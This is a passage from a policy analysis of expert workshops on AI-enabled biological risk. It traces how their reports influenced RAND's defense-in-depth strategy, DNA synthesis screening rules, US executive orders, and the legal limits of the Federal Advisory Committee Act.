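| RAND and Helena, first workshop | 14–15 January 2026 | 20 May 2026 | About four months |
| Responsible Biodesign Workshop (Rivera and colleagues) | 10 January 2025 | June 2025 | About five months |
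| FAS roundtable | 12 June 2025 | January 2026 | About seven months |
| RAND and NTI, Paris | 11 February 2025 | 24 September 2025 | Over seven months |

The Livermore and Bipartisan Commission entries are included for comparison. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, a privately funded group of former senior policymakers, met in public and then gave its own position. In *AI is the next major biodefense tech priority*, it added AI to a list of 15 technologies it wants the United States to invest in for biodefence. Anyone who had followed the meeting could compare the commission's conclusion with what the speakers had said.

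The fastest texts came from single hosts that wrote up their own conclusions or a short summary. Joint projects took longer, perhaps because more people had to approve the wording. Length does not seem to explain the delay, since three background papers written before the roundtable make up more than half of the FAS report, and the findings and policy options take up about eight pages. However, FAS based the options partly on "subsequent analysis", which takes time. As a result, readers also cannot separate what FAS heard from what it worked out later.

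Events can overtake a report before it is published. In May 2025, three months after the Paris workshop, Anthropic introduced stricter safeguards with its model Claude Opus 4 because the model had more knowledge of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons than earlier ones. RAND published the Paris report four months later. The report may take this news into account, but the experts gave their opinions before it came out.

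Publication delays also affect outsiders more than participants. The officials at the FAS roundtable could use what they heard the same afternoon, while scientists who were not there had to wait until January to read it and object. Similarly, participants in RAND and Helena's May workshop began work on proposals from the January workshop 13 days before the public could read about them.

### From two workshops to the RAND strategy

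RAND and Helena divided the work between technical and policy specialists. The 22 people at the first workshop included AI researchers, biotechnology and industry leaders, biosecurity experts and ethicists. Attal-Juncqua and colleagues report that small teams examined different parts of the problem, such as the abilities of AI models, weak points in supply chains and gaps in governance. Each team proposed safeguards and considered what its safeguards would depend on, how they might fail and what trade-offs they would involve.

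On 7 May 2026, 15 experts in biosecurity, health security, AI, national security and foreign policy assessed those proposals and turned them into plans. For each one, they considered how to measure success, what resources it needed, who would have to act and what could go wrong. RAND describes this as moving from a "conceptual technical intervention" to a strategy that someone could carry out.

This order is useful because engineers often propose measures that no agency has the power or money to adopt. But it gave policy specialists the last word. RAND's description of the May group lists only policy expertise, though some members may also have had technical training. A policy specialist who simplifies a safeguard to make it easier to adopt may not notice that it no longer works. A short third session with some of the January participants could have caught such mistakes.

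RAND (2026) then published *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era* on 18 August, with nine measures. Three restrict access to dangerous information and AI tools, and one widens checks on sales of biological materials and on their buyers. Two detect misuse by monitoring AI model use in real time and by sharing warning signs among companies, agencies and governments. The remaining three are meant to deter attackers through early warning, rapid response to outbreaks, and attribution (identifying who was responsible).

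The strategy uses different measures for different attackers. RAND thinks a lack of information or materials can stop a lone person with little money or training. A state or a well-funded group can get around such barriers, so the aim is to persuade it that an attack would fail or be traced. Detection depends on combining information, because a suspicious pattern may show up only when several companies compare what they have seen.

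The strategy has measures for all three themes that RAND mentions from the January workshop. Safeguards on AI address model abilities, checks on sales address supply chains, and sharing warning signs addresses one gap in governance. Some of the concern about how measures might fail also carried over. RAND warns that some of the nine measures will take years to build and that several will work poorly if the United States acts alone.

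The scope narrowed between the January workshop and the August strategy. Attal-Juncqua and colleagues introduced the workshop with the risk that people might misuse AI "intentionally or inadvertently". The strategy addresses only very large deliberate attacks. In a RAND podcast (2026), the interviewer described the threshold as events at least ten times the scale of COVID-19. Steph Guerra, the strategy's lead author, put confirmed COVID-19 deaths at about 7 million, so the threshold would be around 70 million deaths. She still mentioned laboratory accidents as a possible cause of pandemics, but a strategy built around attackers is less useful against them. An official who worries more about accidents or smaller attacks might rank the nine measures differently.

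It is harder to establish whether the strategy drew on the workshops at all. Guerra and three of the strategy's five other named authors also wrote the January proceedings, and RAND published the strategy about three months after the second workshop. But RAND does not mention either workshop in its announcement or in its summary, reprinted in Homeland Security News Wire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era*. In the summary, RAND explains that the authors assessed what different attackers could do at each stage and then how each measure would hinder them. In an interview that RAND published in October 2026, Guerra credited the strategy to "our team".

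Similar content proves little, because RAND researchers already had a list of measures. *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure Artificial Intelligence Development* (Dettman, Lathrop and colleagues, 2025) recommended seven in September 2025, almost four months before the first workshop. Attal-Juncqua co-wrote it and later worked on both the proceedings and the strategy. The later version, *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development* (2026), names the measures. The FAS roundtable had also discussed layered defences before either workshop. The table compares the three.

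| Layer | FAS roundtable, June 2025 | RAND researchers' list, 2025–26 | RAND strategy, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information and AI tools | Model safeguards and access controls | Removing dangerous information, filters on design tools, rewards for reporting flaws | Safeguards for open-source models, managed access |
| Materials | Synthesis screening and other supply-chain checks | Enforcing existing protections, checking design records before DNA synthesis | Wider screening of products and customers |
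| Detecting misuse | Monitoring and incident response | – | Monitoring AI use, sharing warning signs |
| Outbreaks | Preparedness | Disease surveillance and attribution | Early warning, attribution and rapid response |

The earlier RAND list also included AI agents that work on biosecurity, which could belong in several rows. Overall, specialists already agreed on the layers before RAND and Helena invited anyone to the workshops. The workshops probably influenced the strategy through the authors who took part in both, but they may have refined RAND's ideas more than they supplied new ones. A short table showing which of the January proposals RAND had adopted, changed or rejected, with reasons, would have settled the question. It would also have shown the 37 participants what their one or two days of work had achieved.

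The strategy's most distinctive change is to treat outbreak preparation as a deterrent, on the reasoning that an attack looks less attractive if a country can stop its effects quickly. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) highlighted this change and the concern that restricting public biological data could slow science. Guerra told Axios that she favoured large projects to produce the data needed to cure diseases, with tiered access so that only legitimate scientists get the most easily misused datasets. Protein designers had raised similar concerns about access to their tools.

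### What happens to sceptical views

Scholars such as Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Filippa Lentzos stress that a lack of hands-on skill is a barrier to making biological weapons. Laboratory work depends heavily on tacit knowledge, which people gain through practice and cannot easily write down. If that lack of skill is the main obstacle, a chatbot that explains a procedure removes only a small part of it.

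Some recent evidence supports them. A bioengineer writing in War on the Rocks describes a trial that randomly assigned more than 100 students and other volunteers to do laboratory tasks with or without chatbots. Both groups could use the internet. A few people in each group succeeded, and chatbots made no clear difference to overall success. The trial tested models from about 2025, so newer ones might do better. With so few successes, it could also have missed a modest benefit.

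Lack of motive may be a barrier too. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* notes that the United States produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in biology and biomedicine every year, yet biological attacks remain extremely rare. The deadliest in modern US history, the anthrax letters of 2001, killed five people. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University told Transformer that having the skills "doesn't necessarily translate to wanting to use a bioweapon".

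The bioengineer writing in War on the Rocks accepts that any attack would need trained people, but adds that tens of thousands have the training. The need for skill is therefore a better protection against a lone novice than against a group that can recruit. The bioengineer also criticises biologists such as Claus Wilke and David Bellamy for dismissing AI's contribution, and argues for a position between theirs and predictions of human extinction. People disagree partly because they have different attackers in mind, and a good meeting report could make that clear.

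FAS included the sceptical view in its findings, reporting that some guests "cautioned" that tacit knowledge and unreliable data still constrain biology, and citing an article by Lentzos and colleagues in a footnote. It also advised policymakers against overconfidence "in either direction". Sceptics see tacit knowledge as an obstacle for attackers, but the executive summary mentions it only as one reason why people who test models find it difficult to measure how much AI helps.

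That affects the recommendations. Two of the five policy options call for better measurement, which sceptics would probably welcome. The other three do not depend on the results. For example, FAS suggests that developers adopt managed access whether or not tests find that AI gives much help. FAS offered the options only "for discussion purposes", and access would vary with the level of risk, so a sceptic might not object strongly. But the executive summary omits FAS's plainest statement of doubt, that many of the most serious risks "remain speculative".

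None of the five options covers early detection and preparedness, which sceptics could easily support. Participants had called these "no-regret" measures because they reduce harm whatever the cause, and would help in a natural outbreak even if no AI-assisted attack ever happened. FAS did mention that BioWatch, a US programme that tests the air in cities for biological agents, had suffered from false alarms, which may have made FAS cautious. The options also don't address intent, although Yong-Bee Lim's background paper had argued that intent matters as much as ability.

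The Johns Hopkins center recommended firm rules although it called the risk "nascent" and said in a footnote that it was "still unclear" how far AI models would lower the barriers to biological weapons. It argued that a pandemic would be so harmful that governments should require safety measures before the evidence is complete. That is reasonable if the measures impose little burden, and in the footnote the center did ask the government to avoid slowing useful work unnecessarily. But the center also feared that future models could give users tacit knowledge, which sceptics doubt that text can convey. It does not say whether anyone at the meeting challenged this.

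The summary of RAND's strategy said that AI "might lower" the technical, operational and motivational barriers to biological weapons. In the press release, which was meant for a wider audience, Guerra said that AI "is lowering" them. She was more cautious in interviews. She told Axios that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed", and in RAND's October interview she listed the steps that an attacker would still have to complete after getting information from a model. She also said that nobody can easily test the risk from beginning to end.

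Sella Nevo of RAND argued that the strategy does not need to settle the dispute, because RAND designed it to work across a range of possible futures. Deterrence also deals with motive, which the FAS options left out. RAND rejects waiting for proof, arguing that governments would then act too late. A sceptic could answer that monitoring and restricted data impose burdens from the first day, including on scientists who will never be a threat.

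The "if-then" rules from the Paris workshop are a better way to account for doubt in a recommendation. In their account of the workshop, Attal-Juncqua and colleagues acknowledge that experts do not fully understand how capable frontier models are or how much harm they could enable. A sceptic can support such a rule expecting that it will rarely apply, and the test results will show whether that is right.

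## How meeting outputs reach government decisions

Officials who attend a meeting can use what they hear long before the host publishes anything, and some later write rules on the same subject. It is much harder to show that the meeting affected those rules. Hosts reach government in several ways, and some leave better evidence than others.

### Routes into government

The simplest way is for officials to attend. Four people from the UK Cabinet Office joined the Johns Hopkins meeting of November 2023 remotely. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, their job was to carry out recommendations from the UK's Frontier AI Task Force, so they could have used a good argument the same week. But this kind of influence leaves almost no evidence, because officials who rewrite a paragraph after a meeting rarely record why, and the promise not to attribute remarks prevents them from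 naming who made the argument.

A department can also ask a private body to hold a meeting for it. The UK's science department asked the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in 2023, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked the Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC) in 2024. A department that has asked for advice is more likely to use it. But it has already decided that the subject matters, so the host has more influence over how the department acts than whether it does.

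Officials who lack time or expertise sometimes ask outsiders for draft text or bring them into government temporarily. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets US agencies borrow staff from universities and think tanks, which usually keep paying them. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) draws on records released under freedom of information law. The records show that Jason Matheny, then a White House official and now the head of RAND, used the Act to bring in Ben Buchanan from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University think tank that Matheny had directed. Georgetown paid Buchanan's salary, and the government reimbursed the university each month. CSET received $97 million between 2019 and 2021 from Open Philanthropy, which also funds several of the meeting hosts.

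Buchanan later attended the Johns Hopkins meeting on behalf of the National Security Council. He told the Examiner that he had followed all ethics rules and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". The newspaper accepts that donors often support people who already agree with them. An employee on loan can write an idea into a government document, so this route is far more direct than a day's discussion.

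Published advice is easier to see but probably weaker. Any office can read a report such as RAND's strategy of August 2026, but none has to. Hosts can strengthen their published advice by giving evidence to legislators or sitting on official councils. In the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2024), Sophie Rose of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and Piers Millett, who runs an international biosecurity body, answer questions about engineering biology. Both were then members of the UK government's new Biosecurity Leadership Council. Millett said the council gave scientists an informal way to raise worries with officials. Before that, they mainly had an anonymous police tip line, which people were reluctant to use for minor concerns.

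### Telling influence from coincidence

Dates are stronger evidence against influence than for it. President Biden signed his executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, thirty days before the Johns Hopkins meeting, so the meeting could not have shaped it. A proposal made before a decision could have influenced it, but officials may never have read the proposal.

Matching text is stronger evidence of a meeting's influence when the match is unusual, such as an uncommon number or a particular definition. A shared subject is weak evidence, because specialists in this field read the same papers and know one another. For example, *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official* (Panjabi, 2026) proposes that governments agree in advance on warning signs of danger from AI in biology and decide what each sign should trigger. This is very close to the "if-then" rules from the Paris workshop.

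Panjabi traces the idea to 2023, when he was responsible for global health security at the White House. Bird flu had infected a father and killed his daughter in a Cambodian village. His team had already agreed to treat sustained spread between people as the sign of an emergency, and it used that test to decide against alerting the president. Without his account, a reader could easily have credited the workshop with the idea.

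Participants can also describe what happened, but they have their own interests. A think tank wants to look influential to its funders and may want to play down its influence to critics. In RAND's *Safeguarding the Future in the AI Era* (2026), Sella Nevo said that CAST, a RAND center working on AI and security, had been "pivotal in recent years to U.S. policy". But when RAND's part in Biden's order became controversial, a spokesperson described it modestly. Both statements may be sincere, since Nevo was talking about more than that order. An official's account of using outside advice is usually better evidence, because the official gains less from the claim.

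Even with proof of contact, it is hard to know what the government would have done anyway. For example, companies in the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, adopted synthetic DNA screening in 2009, and the US health department issued guidance a year later and updated it in 2023. So every meeting since then that recommended better synthesis screening was supporting an existing policy.

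### The UK workshop and the screening guidance

In October 2023 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience brought together academics, policy staff and companies for the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Nelson and Rose, in *Report launch*, describe the subject as the difficulties of putting synthesis screening into practice. They recommended that the government move in four stages:

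1. Publish guidance that sets baseline standards and explains how to report suspicious orders.
2. Provide shared resources, such as databases, so that screening costs suppliers less.
3. Find out which methods work best, using performance standards and tests.
4. Make screening a legal requirement, with financial incentives to comply.

In October 2024 the UK government published screening guidance. The evidence that the workshop contributed is fairly good. The department had asked for the advice, the guidance came a year later, and Nelson and Rose had listed that step first.

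However, a cautious government would probably have produced guidance anyway. Millett told the Lords committee that the UK's 2023 biological security strategy had already promised to re-examine gene synthesis, and that the Biosecurity Leadership Council was advising on screening, "including explicitly on how to balance" security with innovation. Rose belonged to the council, so the government could have heard the same view from her through two channels and a parliamentary committee.

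The American example probably mattered as well. Workshop participants discussed the updated US guidance, and the White House released a new screening framework the day before Rose and Millett testified in April 2024. Millett suggested that the UK copy the deadlines in Biden's order. He also thought the UK might follow the American use of research funding, because few companies make synthetic DNA in the UK but many scientists there buy it. He warned that if other countries did not discuss shared standards soon, they would have to adopt the American ones or create their own, which might not be compatible.

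The workshop may have had more effect on the details, because officials heard from the companies that would have to do the screening. Rose told the committee that suppliers wanted a legal requirement. Screening costs money, so a company that skips it has an advantage. A legal duty also makes it easier for a supplier to explain to customers why it needs to know who they are. She also said that companies had no agreed definition of a dangerous sequence or a legitimate customer.

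The 2024 guidance did not make screening compulsory. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Melissa Hopkins (2026) lists the UK, the European Union and New Zealand as having initiatives parallel to those in the United States. Hopkins, who works at the Johns Hopkins center and attended its 2023 meeting, argues that American rules on access to the US market could spread screening abroad through economic incentives, without a treaty. If she is right, decisions in Washington may affect British suppliers as much as workshops in London do.

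### EBRC and the draft American standard

The work that the Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC) did for NIST is the best documented of these cases. Biden's order required NIST to work with industry on screening, and NIST met part of that requirement by paying EBRC to hold workshops. EBRC's *Strengthening a Safe and Secure Nucleic Acid Synthesis Ecosystem* (2025) gives the funding agreement's number, the names of the planning committee and the agendas, which is more detail than most private hosts publish.

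EBRC held six two-hour online workshops between April and August 2024 and a two-day in-person meeting in September. DNA suppliers, makers of screening software, researchers, policymakers and security specialists attended. Most sessions began with short talks, followed by a discussion based on worksheets EBRC had written in advance. Participants could type comments directly into the worksheets, which probably helped people who were reluctant to interrupt experts.

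The dates limit how much the workshops can have changed. The White House science office issued its Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening in April 2024, just as they began. It asks suppliers to do six things:

- state publicly that they follow the framework
- screen orders for dangerous sequences
- check customers
- report suspicious orders
- keep records
- protect their computer systems

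The participants therefore had no say in these requirements, but they could advise on how to meet them. EBRC's report includes NIST's draft guide for suppliers, which describes the information they might collect and the steps they might take to show that they follow the framework. EBRC says that NIST wrote the guide in consultation with workshop participants and members of the gene synthesis consortium. NIST had paid for the report and had three staff on the planning committee, so EBRC is unlikely to have exaggerated the consultation.

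Two of the twelve members came from the health department, which, with the three from NIST, brought the number of federal officials to five. The rest included James Diggans of the DNA supplier Twist Bioscience, Kevin Flyangolts of the screening company Aclid, and Sarah Carter, the lead author of NTI's paper on safeguards for design tools. Companies that must follow a standard know which steps would work in practice, but they also have reasons to prefer a weak standard or one that suits products they already sell. Hopkins lists regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control over its own regulation, among the risks of screening policy.

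EBRC recorded disagreement more openly than most hosts. Participants saw value in a shared database of dangerous sequences but raised several questions, including who would decide what went into it, pay for it and maintain it. They also disagreed about how to weigh security against access. This record would be more useful to a government that wanted to build such a database than a statement that experts "called for" one.

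AI came up mainly as a reason to improve screening. EBRC recommended that the US AI Safety Institute and industry regularly test screening tools against sequences designed with AI. Protein designers had asked for similar research in their December 2024 letter and again at their January 2025 workshop. Sebastian Rivera was an author of both EBRC's report and the workshop report, so the agreement partly reflects one person's view.

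EBRC published its report in January 2025, the same month Trump revoked Biden's order. EBRC had recommended that a third party keep a public list of suppliers that said they followed the framework. The Johns Hopkins center already kept one, so it was helping to run a government policy as well as advising government.

### RAND and Biden's executive order

RAND's part in Biden's order drew much more attention. Six weeks before Biden signed it, Jeff Alstott of RAND gave a Senate subcommittee six recommendations in *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (2023). Alstott had worked on technology policy for the National Security Council and the White House science office, and he attended the Johns Hopkins meeting that November.

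He told senators that existing AI models were "already capable of assisting nonstate actors with biological attacks that would cause pandemics". The studies by RAND and OpenAI did not clearly support this claim, but they covered only the planning of an attack, and his claim was broader.

In September 2024 Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to Matheny that the order "captures all six" of Alstott's recommendations (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). The testimony and the order, which is available on govinfo, the US government's publications site, match less closely than he claimed.

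| Subject | Alstott's recommendation | Biden's order |
|---|---|---|
| Large computing clusters | Report them, secure them and check everyone who uses them for very large training runs | Report them; propose rules to identify foreign customers |
| Security of powerful models | Require it above 10^26 training operations | Report the security measures, above the same threshold |
| Safety testing | Independent assessment; government could hold back unsafe models | Developers report the results of tests |
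| Sharing safety problems | A protected channel for companies and government | No equivalent among the duties on developers |
| Customers buying synthetic DNA | Mandatory identity checks, including for buyers of DNA-making machines | A framework to encourage suppliers to check customers |
| Sequences in DNA orders | Mandatory screening above a set length | A framework to encourage screening, with standard methods |

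Biden's order covered most of the same subjects as Alstott's proposals but generally asked for less. It left out Alstott's most demanding ideas, independent assessments and the power to hold back a model. According to CSET, the order for the first time required projects with federal research funding to buy DNA from suppliers that follow screening guidelines.

The most distinctive match is the figure of 10^26, which Alstott suggested as several times larger than any earlier AI system's training run. But he had worked in the two White House offices most concerned with the subject, so he may have been repeating a figure that officials were already discussing. The dates alone do not establish whether the idea went from RAND to the White House or the other way.

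In December 2023 Politico reported on RAND's role under the headline "Think Tank Tied to Tech Billionaires Played Key Role in Biden's AI Order". According to Cruz's account of the article, a senior information scientist (Alstott's title) and other staff at RAND gave the White House "substantial" written drafts, mainly for section 4 of the order, which covers safety and security. Cruz also says that Matheny had acknowledged days before the signing that RAND had helped with drafting.

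RAND described a smaller role, with its spokesperson saying it had provided initial recommendations for some provisions. RAND has also said that Matheny had no part in writing the order and that its researchers supplied technical expertise and analysis because policymakers asked for it. The two sides disagree about how much RAND staff helped, but neither denies that they contributed. RAND's influence is therefore better established than that of any of the meetings.

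Cruz had political reasons to emphasize the connection. He wrote the letter less than two months before a presidential election and called the order a new way to restrict speech. The letter contains useful information about how the order was drafted, but it does not show that RAND wanted censorship.

The order also set a threshold of 10^23 operations, a thousand times lower, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Developers of models above either threshold had to tell the government about their training plans, who held the finished model, how they protected it, and the results of safety tests. Those tests included whether the model made it easier for non-state groups to develop biological weapons.

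Alstott did not mention the biological threshold in his testimony. RAND staff may have suggested it in their drafts, but the figure could equally have come from officials or another adviser.

Alstott had argued that oversight should begin with computing power because a large training run needs thousands of advanced chips, which the government can find before the model exists. This makes sense for chatbots, but protein designers doubted that it worked for their own models, which are often small. The word "sequence" may also have been a problem, because design tools that learn mainly from protein structures might not have counted.

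Even so, there was a case for the threshold, because it required developers to report but did not stop them from releasing anything, and most university laboratories would probably never have reached it. Officials also intended it to be temporary. The commerce secretary was to replace it with better technical conditions after consulting the State, Defense and Energy departments and the director of national intelligence. The order did not list the health department among those to be consulted, and the department was also missing from the Johns Hopkins guest list a month later.

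The protein designers' summit in Seattle took place five days before Biden signed the order. A White House official attended, but by then it was probably too late to change a number in it. The designers objected in writing in December 2024, and Trump ended the rule a few weeks later by revoking the order.

### What became of the Johns Hopkins recommendations

The Johns Hopkins center made four recommendations after its November 2023 meeting. By October 2026, the US government had not fully adopted any of them.

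| Recommendation | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Agencies with AIxBio duties under Biden's order should put pandemic threats first | Trump revoked the order in January 2025 |
| Mandatory safety testing, reporting and oversight before release | No federal requirement; voluntary arrangements only |
| A system for government, companies and biosecurity experts to exchange sensitive information | Voluntary access for government to some models; no clear role for outside biosecurity experts |
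| A federal liability law with a standard of care | Not enacted |

The center wanted agencies to focus on pathogens that could cause a pandemic before turning to other weapons that could kill many people. Revoking the order ended the duties the center wanted agencies to prioritise, but the White House had already issued the screening framework. In March 2025 the National Academies published the study of AI and biosecurity that the order had requested. Concern about biology continued under Trump, whose 2025 AI Action Plan has a section headed "Invest in Biosecurity".

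The center recommended giving an agency the power to hold back untested models, but Congress has not done so. An order Trump signed on 2 June 2026 asks developers to voluntarily give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists objects that nobody outside the agency can catch its mistakes.

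*New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes the order as mainly a response to AI models with cyber abilities. It notes that the administration delayed the order and softened its wording, which supports a common view that technology executives can hold up White House policy. If that view is right, the companies that sent staff to the Johns Hopkins meeting have a much stronger route into government than any meeting host can offer. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, criticised the administration for keeping its framework for these models secret.

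On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of several AI companies signed a White House accord that covers internal monitoring, independent assessments and oversight by company boards. The companies promised stronger controls on risks, including those to biosecurity. Panjabi points out that the accord is voluntary and largely lets the companies decide which safeguards to use and when a risk is serious. He wants independent evaluators to test models before release instead of relying on what companies disclose. The Johns Hopkins center had recommended such testing almost three years earlier.

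California and New York both passed laws regulating the largest AI developers in 2025, without waiting for Congress. California's law requires these developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents, but it does not let the state block the release of a model that fails a test.

The evidence to the House of Lords also suggests that not everyone at the Johns Hopkins meeting agreed with mandatory rules. Rose, who attended the meeting, told the committee five months later that the understanding of AI's biological risks was "too premature to do anything that looks like regulation currently", though rules might become necessary later. She was talking about British policy and may have changed her mind since the meeting, but her public testimony shows a difference of opinion that does not appear in the center's summary.

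The 2026 order gives government some access to models but does little for the biosecurity specialists outside government whom the center wanted to include. The Federation of American Scientists says the order has no criteria for becoming a trusted partner, so experts who might help assess a model cannot tell whether they would qualify. The center had hoped for a lasting forum for exchanging information, with government involvement. Private bodies have done part of this work, including the Frontier Model Forum, which has rules on who should see which test results.

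Congress has not passed the liability law that the center proposed. The center also wanted Congress to consider strict liability for catastrophes, under which a company pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful.

Under the proposal, Congress would override state laws in return for a national standard of care. Trump pursued only the override. In December 2025 he signed an order for a "national framework" on AI that would weaken state laws without replacing them. In EPIC's *The Record* (2025), John Davisson of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, said the order named no legal authority for overriding the states and contained no specific AI policies.

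The most important reason for these results was the 2024 election, which the Johns Hopkins center could not control. The ten White House staff at its meeting worked for an administration that left office less than 14 months later, and whatever they had learned was less useful to their successors. Cruz's letter shows that helping one administration can also damage a host's standing with the next. NIST's career officials were a safer audience because many of them stay when the president changes.

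### Synthesis screening after Biden

The policy that has made the most progress was not one of the center's four recommendations. The center's 2023 summary mentions "regulating biological service providers", which would include DNA suppliers, only in a footnote, as something the government might consider after more research.

Gene synthesis screening remained federal policy after the change of president. In May 2025 Trump signed an order on the safety of biological research. According to *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, he told the White House science office to add ways of enforcing the 2024 screening framework. He also asked for a plan to extend screening to work without federal funding. The AI Action Plan, published that summer, also called for enforcement.

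The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security suggests that it had some influence here. Its *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* says the screening provision was "one of our main recommendations" for the plan. But the guide also explains that the provision mirrors Trump's May 2025 order, which renewed the funding condition from Biden's order. The White House could have copied the provision from Trump's order without reading the center's advice.

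Hopkins attributes the political momentum mainly to bipartisan agreement on national security, support from industry and several biosecurity incidents. She does not credit meetings, although she attended one. Industry support may be the most important difference between screening and the center's 2023 recommendations. DNA suppliers had asked for a legal duty to screen because it would stop rivals from undercutting them. AI companies had no similar reason to want mandatory tests or liability for harm.

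The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* calls the resulting system for federally funded science workable. But a president can attach conditions to federal grants much more easily than he can regulate private buyers who take no federal money, so Congress would have to cover those buyers.

The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) would make the commerce secretary write regulations on the security of DNA synthesis. Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the bill on 29 January 2026. According to the National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026), suppliers would have to screen orders and customers, and NIST would get a place to test biosecurity tools. The bill also calls for a review of how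 federal agencies divide their biosecurity powers.

Alstott had recommended mandatory screening of customers and orders in 2023. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2026) praised the bill a week after its introduction and noted that many leading American biotechnology companies already met the standards. So the bill has support from experts, industry and both parties, broader support than any of the center's 2023 recommendations had.

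That has not been enough so far. The Senate sent the bill to its Commerce Committee, which Cruz has chaired since 2025, and Panjabi wrote in October 2026 that the bill had not moved since January. Until Congress acts, the federal requirement to buy from suppliers that screen depends mainly on conditions that a president attached to grants, and a later president could remove those conditions as easily as Trump revoked Biden's order.

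## Who can check these meetings

The host of a meeting answers mainly to its own board and funders, while the officials who use the meeting's advice answer to the president, Congress and the courts. A board can replace a director, a funder can refuse to renew a grant, and the Internal Revenue Service can withdraw the tax exemption of a nonprofit that campaigns for candidates or lobbies too much. None of them would normally ask whether the host invited enough protein designers or summarised a discussion fairly. Guests could ask, but the host chose them, and people it left out may never learn that the meeting took place.

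Private organisations can meet anyone they like, and officials may join them. The public has a stronger interest in these meetings when officials act on the advice, because a government could rely on a narrow group without anyone knowing. In the United States, Congress addressed this problem in 1972 with the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA), but only for some groups.

### When a group counts as an advisory committee

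The Act now forms a chapter of the U.S. Code's *Federal Advisory Committees* (2023). A group falls under it if it passes four tests:

1. It is a committee, panel, conference, task force or something similar.
2. A law, the president or a federal agency "established" it, or the president or an agency "utilized" it.
3. Its purpose is to give the president or federal agencies advice or recommendations.
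4. No exemption applies. The Act exempts groups made up wholly of federal employees, committees that advise the Central Intelligence Agency or the Federal Reserve, and some that advise the Director of National Intelligence.

The congressional staff at the Washington roundtable held by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) did not affect its legal position, because advice to Congress does not count.

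A group that passes all four tests has several duties. The table compares them with what the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security did in November 2023, when the Act did not apply to it. Some details come from the regulation that implements the Act, *Federal Advisory Committee Management* (2025), in the Code of Federal Regulations.

| Subject | Duty under the Act or regulation | Johns Hopkins meeting |
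|---|---|---|
| Charter | File one before meeting, with the committee's aims, yearly cost and the official it reports to | No charter; aims in the report |
| Membership | Balance the points of view fairly | Host's choice |
| Notice | Announce the meeting at least seven days ahead | Invitation only |
| Access | Let the public attend and submit statements | Closed |
| Record | Keep minutes that list those present and describe the discussion and conclusions | Attendee list, agenda and the host's conclusions |
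| Federal control | Have a federal official approve the agenda and attend | Host's agenda |
| Duration | Close after two years unless renewed | One day |

The minutes do not have to identify who made each remark, so a host could produce a similar record without breaking a promise of non-attribution. The chair must certify the minutes within 90 days. FAS took about seven months to report on its one-day roundtable.

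When a presidential committee publishes a report, the president must tell Congress within a year what he proposes to do about its recommendations, or why he will do nothing. No official had to give the Johns Hopkins center reasons for not adopting its four recommendations.

The Act also has gaps. An agency head can close a session for specified reasons if the decision is in writing, but the committee must then publish a summary of its activities at least once a year. The rules generally don't cover subcommittees that report only to their parent committee, or meetings held to gather information before a public debate. An agency that wanted to could therefore move much of the real discussion out of public view.

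### Why private meetings usually fall outside the Act

The main ruling is the U.S. Supreme Court's 1989 decision in *Public Citizen v. Department of Justice*. Since 1952 the Justice Department had asked a committee of the American Bar Association, the national lawyers' organisation, to rate candidates for federal judgeships. The committee worked in confidence. When it refused to release names, reports and minutes, the Washington Legal Foundation sued, and the campaign group Public Citizen joined the case. They argued that the department "utilized" the committee, which it clearly did in the everyday sense of the word.

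The Court accepted that they could sue, because being refused information was a real injury. But it called "utilize" a "woolly verb". Taken literally, the word would make the Act apply whenever a president asked a civil rights group about an appointment or consulted his own party about a cabinet. The justices therefore traced the word to its origin, an order that President Kennedy issued in 1962. No administration had applied that order to the lawyers' committee, which was formed privately, took no federal money and was not managed by officials. The justices concluded that Congress had not meant the Act to cover the committee.

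The justices described the question as close. The deciding concern was that applying the Act might have interfered with the president's constitutional power to nominate judges. That concern is weaker when an agency asks for advice on DNA screening, so the ruling protects a biosecurity meeting less firmly than it protected the lawyers. Three of the eight justices who took part agreed only with the result.

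The regulation removes most of the remaining doubt, in the hosts' favour. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the government "utilizes" a group only if it exercises "actual management or control" over how the group operates. The regulation gives examples of activities outside the Act, including:

- committees that private bodies create and the government does not manage
- groups whose members each give an official individual advice
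- roundtables and workshops that seek individual views and not a consensus
- meetings with existing organisations that already have views to share

The General Services Administration, which oversees advisory committees, rewrote this regulation in December 2025 as part of the Trump administration's deregulation programme. According to its *Federal Management Regulation* (2025), the agency removed text that the law did not require. Older guidance, which FindLaw reproduces, explained that an "individual" advising an agency could speak for an organisation. Six AI companies could therefore each have stated their corporate positions at one meeting without becoming a committee. The current regulation keeps the exception for individual advice but omits that explanation.

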